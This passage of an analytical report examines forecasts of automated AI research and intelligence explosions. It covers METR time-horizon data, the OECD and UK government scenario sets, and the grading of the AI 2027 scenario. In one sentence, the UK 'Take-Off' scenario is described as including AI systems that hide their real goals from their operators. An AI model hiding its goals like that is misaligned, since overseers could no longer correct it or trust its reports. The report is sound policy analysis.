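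One condition for full automation to then lead to accelerating progress is that *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of *r* by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for three subfields of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but of the 90 per cent intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), only the third excludes values below 1.

These estimates come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes them too high. Suppose software quality doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort (an *r* of 1.4). If half of that improvement depended on computers becoming more powerful, the true figure with a fixed stock of computers would be 0.7, and progress would fade after automation. The estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training,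 which could mean they are too low. They measure research effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which could bias them either way.

Computing power could also become a bottleneck directly. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI alone would have enough computers to run the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers. But these automated researchers would have to share whatever computers were left for their experiments.

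The effect of that shortage depends on whether small experiments give reliable results. Suppose researchers can trust a result only if they test it at 1 per cent of the size of the largest training run. If they make training ten times more efficient, they can repeat last year's experiments with a tenth of the compute. But their company will use the same improvement to train a much more capable system, and experiments at 1 per cent of that system's scale will need as much compute as the old ones did. The company therefore cannot run more useful experiments, even if it has many more automated researchers.

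Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu (2025) that AI software could not improve explosively on its own if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The computing bottleneck is much weaker if researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. They already do this for some purposes, such as predicting how performance improves with scale, but nobody knows how many important ideas work only in large systems. METR reported that no bottleneck at Anthropic was strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing, so the company had not yet faced the situation that the models describe.

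Chan and colleagues, whose members include academics and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think productivity gains from AI had not reached the level needed to start one by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

### What researchers and forecasters expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading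 companies, who know more about internal progress but also have more incentive to believe in such growth.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through their publications on self-improving AI, and asked participants to recommend others who had thought deeply about the subject, so that share does not represent the whole field.

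The interviews contain a prediction that outsiders can already check. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. A year later, METR had to examine Anthropic's unreleased models to see the full speed-up. But companies have also sold many models that speed up research, so the prediction was only partly right.

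Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend underestimated progress, though by less than it first seemed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a forecast made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and chose 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of a figure between 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours within two and a half months, which made the forecast look much too low. But by November the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, close to Cotra's estimate. Unreliable long readings on the old tasks may explain part of the early surprise.

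Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend further and project that AI systems will handle tasks of several months by the middle of 2028. The November figures lead to a similar result, since 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, becomes about six months of full-time work by then. Even if progress stays exponential, with no further acceleration, a planner could therefore face AI systems able to carry out many whole research projects.

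### Telling a faster exponential from self-reinforcing growth

The most obvious test, whether the doubling time keeps falling, is hard to apply to the time horizon. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon will grow tenfold in a year. If each doubling instead takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, the doubling time will fall to about 2.8 months and the horizon will grow about 14-fold. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach roughly 270 hours in the first case and 370 in the second, a difference smaller than the possible error in the horizons. To detect the difference, METR would have to use the same tasks throughout and compare slopes, and it would need tasks that take people many weeks.

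Analysts would also need to measure AI's help separately, for example by repeating METR's randomised experiment with each new model. If AI's help multiplies researchers' speed by 1.8 every four months, research effort is growing at a steady rate, and the standard model of research predicts steady progress. If each further 1.8-fold gain takes less time than the last, the feedback is strengthening.

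Changes in investment could provide another test. If a company's staff and computing power stopped growing but its models kept improving at the same rate or faster, AI's contribution would be the most likely explanation. If progress slowed as growth in computing power slowed, investment would have contributed more to earlier progress than the time horizon suggests. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. This would let analysts make the comparison before growth in either input stopped.

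Where the gains occur also matters. Reasoning training should mainly improve work that a computer can check. To take over research, AI systems would also have to get better at choosing questions, designing useful evaluations and inventing training methods. They were still weak at all three in tests in 2026. Rapid improvement in these skills, followed some months later by faster progress on other measures, would be much stronger evidence of self-reinforcing growth than another record time horizon.

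## Do official AI scenario sets leave out acceleration?

Official scenario sets for AI do include acceleration. In 2026 the British government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, each published a set that ends with AI matching or surpassing people at nearly all intellectual work by about 2030. But a scenario labelled as acceleration can still be too slow or too vague to test a plan. The OECD set gives a number for acceleration but doesn't derive it from a cause, while the British set gives a cause but no number.

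### Four speeds at the OECD

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has two variations, and in one variation of the fastest scenario, AI exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, and a larger OECD group checked the scenarios. As an OECD working paper, it gives its authors' views, not those of member governments.

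An annex gives each scenario a path for the time horizon. For software engineering, the paths start from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and a doubling time of seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stays there. If it slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. If it continues, every doubling takes seven months. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Hobbs and colleagues applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, with doubling times from 2.5 months for scientific questions to 20 months for driving.

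The accelerating path has the form of self-reinforcing growth. Its doublings take 7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on, and the first *n* of them take

70 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into 70 months. If the count starts in August 2025, the horizon would become infinite in June 2031, just after the period the set covers. Early on, the accelerating path is hard to tell from the continuing one. After 15 months, the horizon has grown 4.9-fold if progress accelerates and 4.4-fold if it continues at the same rate.

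Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary" and acknowledge how much the arrival date depends on it. If each doubling came 30 per cent faster than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3 per cent it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. These dates are all consistent with a threshold of about 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase. Starting from a horizon of a little over two hours, that is roughly 1,200 years of full-time human work. Most governments would want to be ready long before AI systems could handle tasks of that length, so the arrival dates are a poor guide to how much time they have to prepare.

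The paper attributes the acceleration to larger training runs, new breakthroughs and growing help from AI coding assistants. The evidence it presents on that help conflicted in 2025. In randomised trials at three large companies, assistants raised the rate at which developers completed tasks by 26 per cent. Another trial found that they slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent, although the developers thought they had worked faster. None of this evidence determines the 10 per cent. In the standard model of research, acceleration depends on whether AI's contribution outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The OECD path assumes that it does.

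The historical comparison also provides little evidence about a feedback loop. Hobbs and colleagues compare the accelerating scenario to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. This example supports the possibility of very fast progress, but the fall came from new sequencing methods rather than from sequencing machines designing better ones.

### Testing the four paths

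The annex contains two starting values for GPT-5, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. The first looks like a slip for 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. The published scenarios also fit the lower value. They give a horizon of 4 hours if progress stalls, which is closer to double 137 minutes (4.6 hours) than to double 217 minutes (7.2 hours).

When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 per cent, to about 212 minutes. The higher starting value, 217 minutes, happens to be close to that figure, so a path that starts from it is fairer to compare with results on the enlarged set.

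| Path | November 2026, from 137 minutes | November 2026, from 217 minutes | OECD figure for mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 8.4 hours | 13 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 10 hours | 16 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 11 hours | 18 hours | over 1 month |

METR reported horizons of about 12 hours in February 2026 and up to 27 hours in November. The four paths hardly differ during the first doubling, so they all projected nearly the same horizon for February, about 4 hours from the lower starting point and 6.5 hours from the higher one. When the OECD published the paper that month, the reported horizon was already 1.8 to 2.9 times as long as any of the paths projected. In November it was 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as the fastest path projected.

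Measurement error could explain part of this. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just over half to more than twice its central estimate. If the February figure was equally uncertain, its range would start at about 7 hours, only just above the 6.5 hours on the paths with the higher starting value. METR had also changed its tasks again by November, and 27 hours was the best result for any public model. The comparison therefore cannot show exactly how much too slow the accelerating path was. But both results were above every path from either starting value, so the paths failed in the same way as the IEA's solar scenarios.

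Hobbs and colleagues can fairly answer that the paths were illustrative and only one of many inputs. Their written scenarios run from a plateau to superintelligence, which covers everything that happened in 2026, so the problem affects planners who wanted numbers.

Most of the error came from the starting doubling time of seven months, which was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. METR's original tasks already gave 3.6 months for models since 2024, the same as its November 2026 estimate. A horizon that doubled steadily every 3.6 months would stay above the OECD's accelerating path until about May 2030. On the slowest plausible reading of the recent data, the horizon grew from 212 minutes to 27 hours in 15 months. That is a doubling time of 5.1 months, and a steady trend at that rate would still stay ahead until late 2028. The "Progress Accelerates" scenario is therefore behind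 a continuation of recent progress for at least three years.

A forecaster who had used the recent trend would also have been wrong. Doubling every 3.6 months from August 2025 gives 41 hours in November 2026 from the lower start and 65 from the higher, which is too long by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4. The accelerating path was too short by the same factors. A set with both paths would have contained the November result. From the higher start, it would also have come close to the February result, with 11.5 hours against the reported 12. Extrapolating trends could have produced a good range here, but only by including the short trend as well as the long one.

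### What the one-month limit hides

Hobbs and colleagues cap every path at 43,830 minutes, which they describe as roughly one month, because they assume that the time horizon stops being a useful measure beyond that. The cap is a reasonable precaution, since nobody has a good set of tasks that long. But 43,830 minutes is about 730 hours, which is a calendar month counted day and night. METR's horizon measures working time, and a full-time employee works only about 170 hours a month, so the cap is equivalent to more than four months of work.

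The same conversion makes all the longer figures look smaller than they are. The "24 days" horizon in the continuing scenario is about 585 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work. The "2 days" in the slowing scenario is about 57 hours, well over a working week. A minister who reads "24 days" will probably picture about a month of one employee's work, and so underestimate the horizon by a factor of three.

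The limit also removes the main difference between steady and self-reinforcing growth. Without it, the accelerating path would reach about 90,000 hours by mid-2030, or 45 years of full-time work, around 155 times as long as the continuing path. That number isn't a literal forecast, but the published scenarios show only 24 days for the continuing path and "over 1 month" for the accelerating one. For mathematics and computer use, they show "over 1 month" for both. A planner who compared only these figures could reasonably decide that acceleration needed no separate plan.

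The paper's capability ratings have a similar ceiling. They go from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, so the superintelligence variation receives "above 5" for seven of its nine abilities. The written descriptions are more informative. In the continuing scenario, people still set the direction and limits of the work, while in the accelerating scenario, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. A department could test its plans against that difference without using the time horizon.

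### Britain's first set

Officials developed the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. Even at the slower doubling time of seven months, the horizon of leading AI systems would have grown about fivefold in between.

The Government Office for Science's later report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes how its team chose the scenarios. The team began with five uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI, safety, use and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team used morphological analysis to test each outcome against all the others and removed the combinations it judged implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

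Fast progress remained in the final set after both the consistency test and the vote, either of which could easily have removed it. Two of the five final scenarios scored 5 out of 5 for capability, and a third scored 4. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release powerful open-source models that cause accidents and help criminals. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate across all its uses.

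The procedure recorded only how capable AI would be in 2030, though, not how it got there. A jump in 2029, steady exponential growth and a feedback loop in AI research could all score 5. The scenario summaries also describe the resulting systems and their effects without explaining what made the systems so capable. That is enough for a department that wants to know whether its policy would work in 2030, but one that wants a few years' warning also needs to know which developments to watch for.

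The high-capability scenarios in the 2023 set have held up better than the low-capability ones. When officials revised the set in 2026, they replaced "AI Disappoints" with a scenario called "Slow Burn", because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively. They also redefined the capability scale so that even the lowest score for 2030 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The high-capability scenarios needed less correction, but they have not yet been properly tested, since they describe 2030.

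Other parts of the 2023 set have held up so far. It expected a few large technology companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, and they still did in 2026. It warned that some aspects would soon become dated. Its main weakness was therefore that it didn't explain how AI might become so capable, which the 2026 set does.

### Take-Off

The Government Office for Science now uses six uncertainties because it has separated job losses from the use of AI. Its five new scenarios follow three paths for AI capability. On the slow path, AI systems speed up AI research but do not fully automate it. On the continuing path, they automate a large part of it, but with diminishing returns because computing power and good data become scarce. On the fastest path, which only the "Take-Off" scenario follows, automated research sets off "rapid recursive improvements", and from 2029 leading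 systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

This is a structural change with a stated cause. The second and third paths also differ on whether automating much of AI research leads to an explosion, the central question in the economics of automated research. A department that reads both can see that either outcome is possible.

The set does not specify how fast the loop would run or give a doubling time for Take-Off. It also offers no measurement that would show, in 2027 or 2028, which path the world was on. Its figures for current speed are inconsistent. The introduction reports that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling every 3.1 months. An annex gives the doubling time as about seven months, which would have raised 4 minutes to only 39 minutes over the same period. Two points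 are a weak basis for a trend, but the discrepancy is too large to ignore.

The Government Office for Science sensibly cautions that the time horizon covers structured, checkable work, and that its faster scenarios do not simply extrapolate any one benchmark. It therefore relied on judgement to set the speed of Take-Off, so readers need to know what would change that judgement.

The scenarios also leave a gap between the second path and the third. Two of the five have a capability score of 1, two have 3 and one has 5. None covers a future in which AI systems double the pace of AI progress for several years but never take over the research completely. Progress would be much faster than on the continuing path but much less dramatic than in Take-Off. METR's findings at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this speedup may have begun. Planners who treat Take-Off as the only form of acceleration may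 dismiss early signs of a milder one.

Take-Off also combines fast progress with AI systems that hide their real goals from their operators, an arms race between the United States and China, and unemployment above recession levels. These could well occur together. The Government Office for Science argues that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and that more capable systems intensify rivalry between states. But if a policy fails in Take-Off, its designers will struggle to tell whether the cause was speed, loss of control or mass unemployment.

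The 2023 set had two scenarios with top capability, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with a score of 4, so a department could see how much safety mattered when AI was very advanced. Officials merged the two in 2026 because they overlapped, and gave the new scenario a safety score of 1. As a result, the current set has no example of very rapid progress with AI systems that remain under control.

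The report also describes some breaks outside its main scenarios. Its notes on the 2030s say that complete automation of AI research could suddenly produce vastly superhuman systems in a world that had been on the continuing path, and that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough. The report also recommends testing plans against shocks, much as American defence planners used wild cards. Its three examples are a failure of safety checks, large technology companies losing their lead, and unexpected agreement on global standards, so they do not include a Take-Off that arrives two years early.

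### Automated research as an axis

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI* in 2025. The scenario set is not official, but it addresses the same policymakers. It has two main variables. The first is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose AI, or whether progress levels off and gives way to narrower systems. The second is whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. The five main scenarios, each with two endings, range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

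With this design, reviewers cannot quietly drop acceleration late in the project, because doing so would remove half the framework. However, the first variable combines automated AI research with fast progress, and one may happen without the other. AI systems could do most AI research while progress stayed at its old pace because the remaining problems had become harder. Progress could also be fast without automation if companies kept increasing their computing power. Neither future fits clearly at either end of the axis.

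The slowest scenario, "Plateau", has a jump in one of its endings. Progress flattens as developers run out of good data and investors lose interest. In 2027 a fictional leading company makes a final attempt with five times as much computing power as anyone has used for a public model. In one ending the gains are modest and AI shares collapse. In the other, the new system works reliably over much longer tasks, but policymakers regard it as an isolated success and largely overlook what it means. Rivals match it within months, and criminals are soon using modified versions.

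Unlike the OECD paths, the second ending can test whether governments that relaxed during a slowdown could react when it ended. Hobbs and colleagues mention that progress could be fast until 2027 and then level off, but each of their four paths follows one rule from start to finish.

### How the sets compare

| Set | Method | Fastest scenario | Stated mechanism | Probabilities | What is missing |
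|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD, 2026) | Evidence review, interviews and four extrapolated paths | AI matches or surpasses people at most or all abilities by 2030 | Larger training runs, breakthroughs and AI coding assistants | None | A path at the recent doubling time, and a basis for the 10 per cent |
| Government Office for Science (written 2023) | 32 combinations reduced to five | Two scenarios with the top capability score | Summaries describe the systems, not how they arise | None in the summary | The route to high capability |
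| Government Office for Science (2026) | Same framework with six uncertainties | Take-Off, from 2029 | Automated AI research | Outside its scope | Speed, warning signs, and milder or safer acceleration |
| Centre for Future Generations (2025) | Two main variables, five scenarios and ten endings | Intelligence explosion | Automated AI research | Scenarios chosen for plausibility and diversity | Automated research without acceleration |

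No set in the table leaves out rapid progress altogether. The OECD's numerical path includes a discontinuity, but it is too mild. The acceleration in Take-Off is not mild, but readers cannot check the judgement behind its size and timing.

The sets look more similar than they would if their teams had worked independently. Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, also advised on the 2026 British set, and the OECD team interviewed an official from Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped produce that set. Both sets use identical words to describe the robots in their fastest scenario. Their agreement about the range of plausible futures is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

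### The slow scenarios went out of date first

Events have so far contradicted the slow scenarios more than the fast ones, although critics of continuity bias usually worry about the fast end of a set. In the OECD's stalling scenario, the software horizon remains at about 4 hours until 2030, but METR reported three times that in the month the scenario was published. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", progress has flattened by late 2026, which did not happen. The slow scenarios in the British set of 2026 are still possible because their slowdown begins after 2028.

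AI progress could still stall, but now at a much higher level. Even the OECD's slowing scenario allows little further growth, since its 57 hours in mid-2030 is only about double the 27 hours of November 2026. A government that uses the slow scenarios to decide what it can safely postpone needs to update them at least as often as the fast ones.

The middle scenarios may be too slow as well. In both the OECD and British versions, AI systems in 2030 can complete many professional tasks that would take a person about a month. A horizon of one working month is less than three doublings from 27 hours. It would arrive in about ten months at the recent pace and about 19 months at the old one, so by mid-2028 either way. However, the two sets describe a wide range of professional work, much of it hard to check. If AI systems continue to do worse on such work than on METR's tasks, 2030 could be about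 right.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and the experts they consulted also had little confidence in their own predictions. But the paper reports that these experts expected performance in 2030 to match the slowing and continuing scenarios, although all of them considered a wide range plausible. Readers will probably treat those two scenarios as the most likely, so they get a rough forecast anyway, without learning how much weight to give the other two.

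The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report. This matters little when a department is testing whether a policy would survive Take-Off, but more when it has to decide how much to spend. Suppose preparing for Take-Off costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage if it happened. The preparation is worth its cost if the probability of Take-Off is above 5 per cent, but the department cannot tell from the scenario set whether it is 1 per cent or 30.

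There is a little evidence about the third kind of failure, in which users ignore a discontinuity that a set describes well. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It dropped both slow scenarios, kept Take-Off and the two with continuing progress, and extended all three further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to check whether the results were credible.

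In this case, the users kept the most extreme scenario and discarded the mildest. But the department also treated advanced AI as a given, and asked how the health system should adopt it, govern it and benefit from it. It no longer asked how quickly AI might arrive, which is the main difference between Take-Off and the other two scenarios. The published case study describes the interviews and the revised scenarios, but doesn't mention any budget, contract or staffing plan that changed as a result.

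## How have scenarios built on automated AI research fared?

The official scenario sets treat automated AI research as one possibility among several, while a few independent forecasters have built detailed, dated scenarios around it. The best known of these, *AI 2027*, predicted somewhat faster progress over the following year than actually occurred, but many other forecasters underestimated progress by a larger margin. Most of the scenario's self-reinforcing growth happens in 2027, so it is too early to judge that part.

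### Two forerunners

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, describing each year from 2022 to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he anticipated popular chatbots, models that reason step by step, $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he feared. Kokotajlo had planned to continue the story to AGI and beyond but stopped at 2026, so its good record covers only years when people still did AI research.

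Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that the computing power used for training grew about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed a similar gain, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Four years of such growth had led from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner argued that a similar leap by 2027 could produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job, and that millions of copies might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

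The first half of this argument extrapolates trends, and it has held up well. Computing power and algorithms have stayed close to his trend lines, and investment has exceeded them. He was wrong that open models would fade, since the best Chinese ones are only months behind the leading American systems. The second half depends on a structural change, and his trend lines provide no evidence about how fast research would proceed after that change.

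### How AI 2027 was built

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until its AI systems far surpass people. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on extrapolated trends, war games and expert comments. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They later added a second, more hopeful ending.

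The dates come from a two-stage calculation. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolates METR's time horizon to a length the forecasters consider sufficient. The other estimates when AI systems will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, then adds time for the gaps between these tidy problems and real work. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

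The second stage uses a research multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. Kokotajlo's team estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the multiplier, which rises along the way. They assigned a multiplier of about 5 to the superhuman coder and about 25 to a system that matches the best human researchers at every part of the job.

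If people would need four years to get from the first of these milestones to the second, a constant multiplier of 5 shortens the step to almost ten months. If the multiplier instead rises from 5 to 25 by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the step takes less than five months. Later steps might take people decades, but by then the multiplier is in the hundreds, so the scenario reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. The scenario gives a cause and a speed for self-reinforcing growth, which neither official set does. But the forecasters had to choose the multipliers largely by judgement, because nobody had measured one that high.

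### Grading the run-up

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside review, found that events were about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. That is about 83 per cent of the predicted pace over the six months since the scenario's publication. The reviewer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The assessment converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Averaged by category, progress was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

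The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The prediction that mattered most for the feedback loop, how much AI would speed up AI software research, was badly off. The group estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about the same as it had originally assumed for the start of the story.

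The 65 per cent figure also depends on how the group averaged its results. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace projected by a central run of the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error.

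The group then used the grade to revise its dates. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The simpler calculation slows progress after automated coding by the same factor as progress before it, but the two depend on different things. AI systems could learn to code on schedule and then speed up research much less than the scenario assumes, or learn late and speed it up more.

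Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, regraded the story in August and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from the AI Futures Project's removal of old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the poor result on SWE-bench. The story's political forecasts were less accurate. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, although Chinese models were about seven months behind the leaders, close to the predicted six.

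*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares the story with the news after one year. FutureSearch had contributed its own, slower forecast to the original project. The clearest match is in hacking. In the story, a model trained to write code becomes a good hacker as a side effect. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that arose in much the same way. Other matches are looser. In the story, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to designate a whole company, Anthropic, as a supply-chain risk.

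Anyone who searches a long story for parallels will find some, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it cannot measure how many details were right. The change in its own forecast is more informative. Although it found the year's events unnervingly close to the story, it moved its median date for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

### The forecasters change their minds

The scenario's authors have revised their dates more than FutureSearch has. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By January 2026 he expected a similar milestone in early 2032, and by August he expected it in January 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April. By August he had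 moved it to November 2027.

The later dates at the start of 2026 came partly from a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments), and then the resulting acceleration. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

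In November 2026, METR's findings at Anthropic suggested that this correction had been a mistake. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and that reality was therefore five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

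The claim that reality is ahead of the story's schedule depends on METR's central estimate, a doubled pace. If AI's 80 per cent share is applied on a logarithmic scale, that estimate gives an AI speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 1.2 to 2.4. In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which would make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast if better algorithms supply about half of it. If the true figure were 1.2, reality would be behind the story again.

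Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the group has revised its dates too quickly. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, and in one model, doubling the usual growth in that computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier explained METR's figure by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times faster. But a company with that speedup would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best AI models. The median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40 per cent of the team's headcount to avoid going back to GPT-5.2, which implies that researchers are about 1.3 times faster. This understates AI's total effect because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is still far below seven.

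Tadepalli also points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect slow progress mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to systems that surpass experts at everything. That step may require data from medicine, law or factories, which AI companies cannot generate by running more experiments on their own computers.

Even if METR's estimate is right, the group's methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Simple extrapolations put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to runs that match that estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The November evidence is the first direct sign of the loop that *AI 2027* describes. But in that scenario the multiplier eventually reaches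 the hundreds, and evidence for a multiplier of 1.7 is little help in judging whether it could.

### Who expected too little?

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress. Epoch AI analysed the results.

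| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
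| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but predicted only about half of the actual revenue, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. Even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them assumed would have given at most $19 billion. Some of the low forecasts on Cybench came from people who thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate its trend.

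Over one year, the forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, so one-year accuracy doesn't show whose long-range view is better.

*AI 2027* predicted too much progress over one year, but forecasters with less interest in AI made larger errors in the other direction over three years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and in 2025 it checked their short-range forecasts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on standard AI tests.

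Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review AGI forecasting for RAND and call the field's infrastructure immature. Too few forecasts can be checked yet to show who is well calibrated, and almost no independent researchers have tested the most influential forecasting models. Answers also depend heavily on how questions are worded. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

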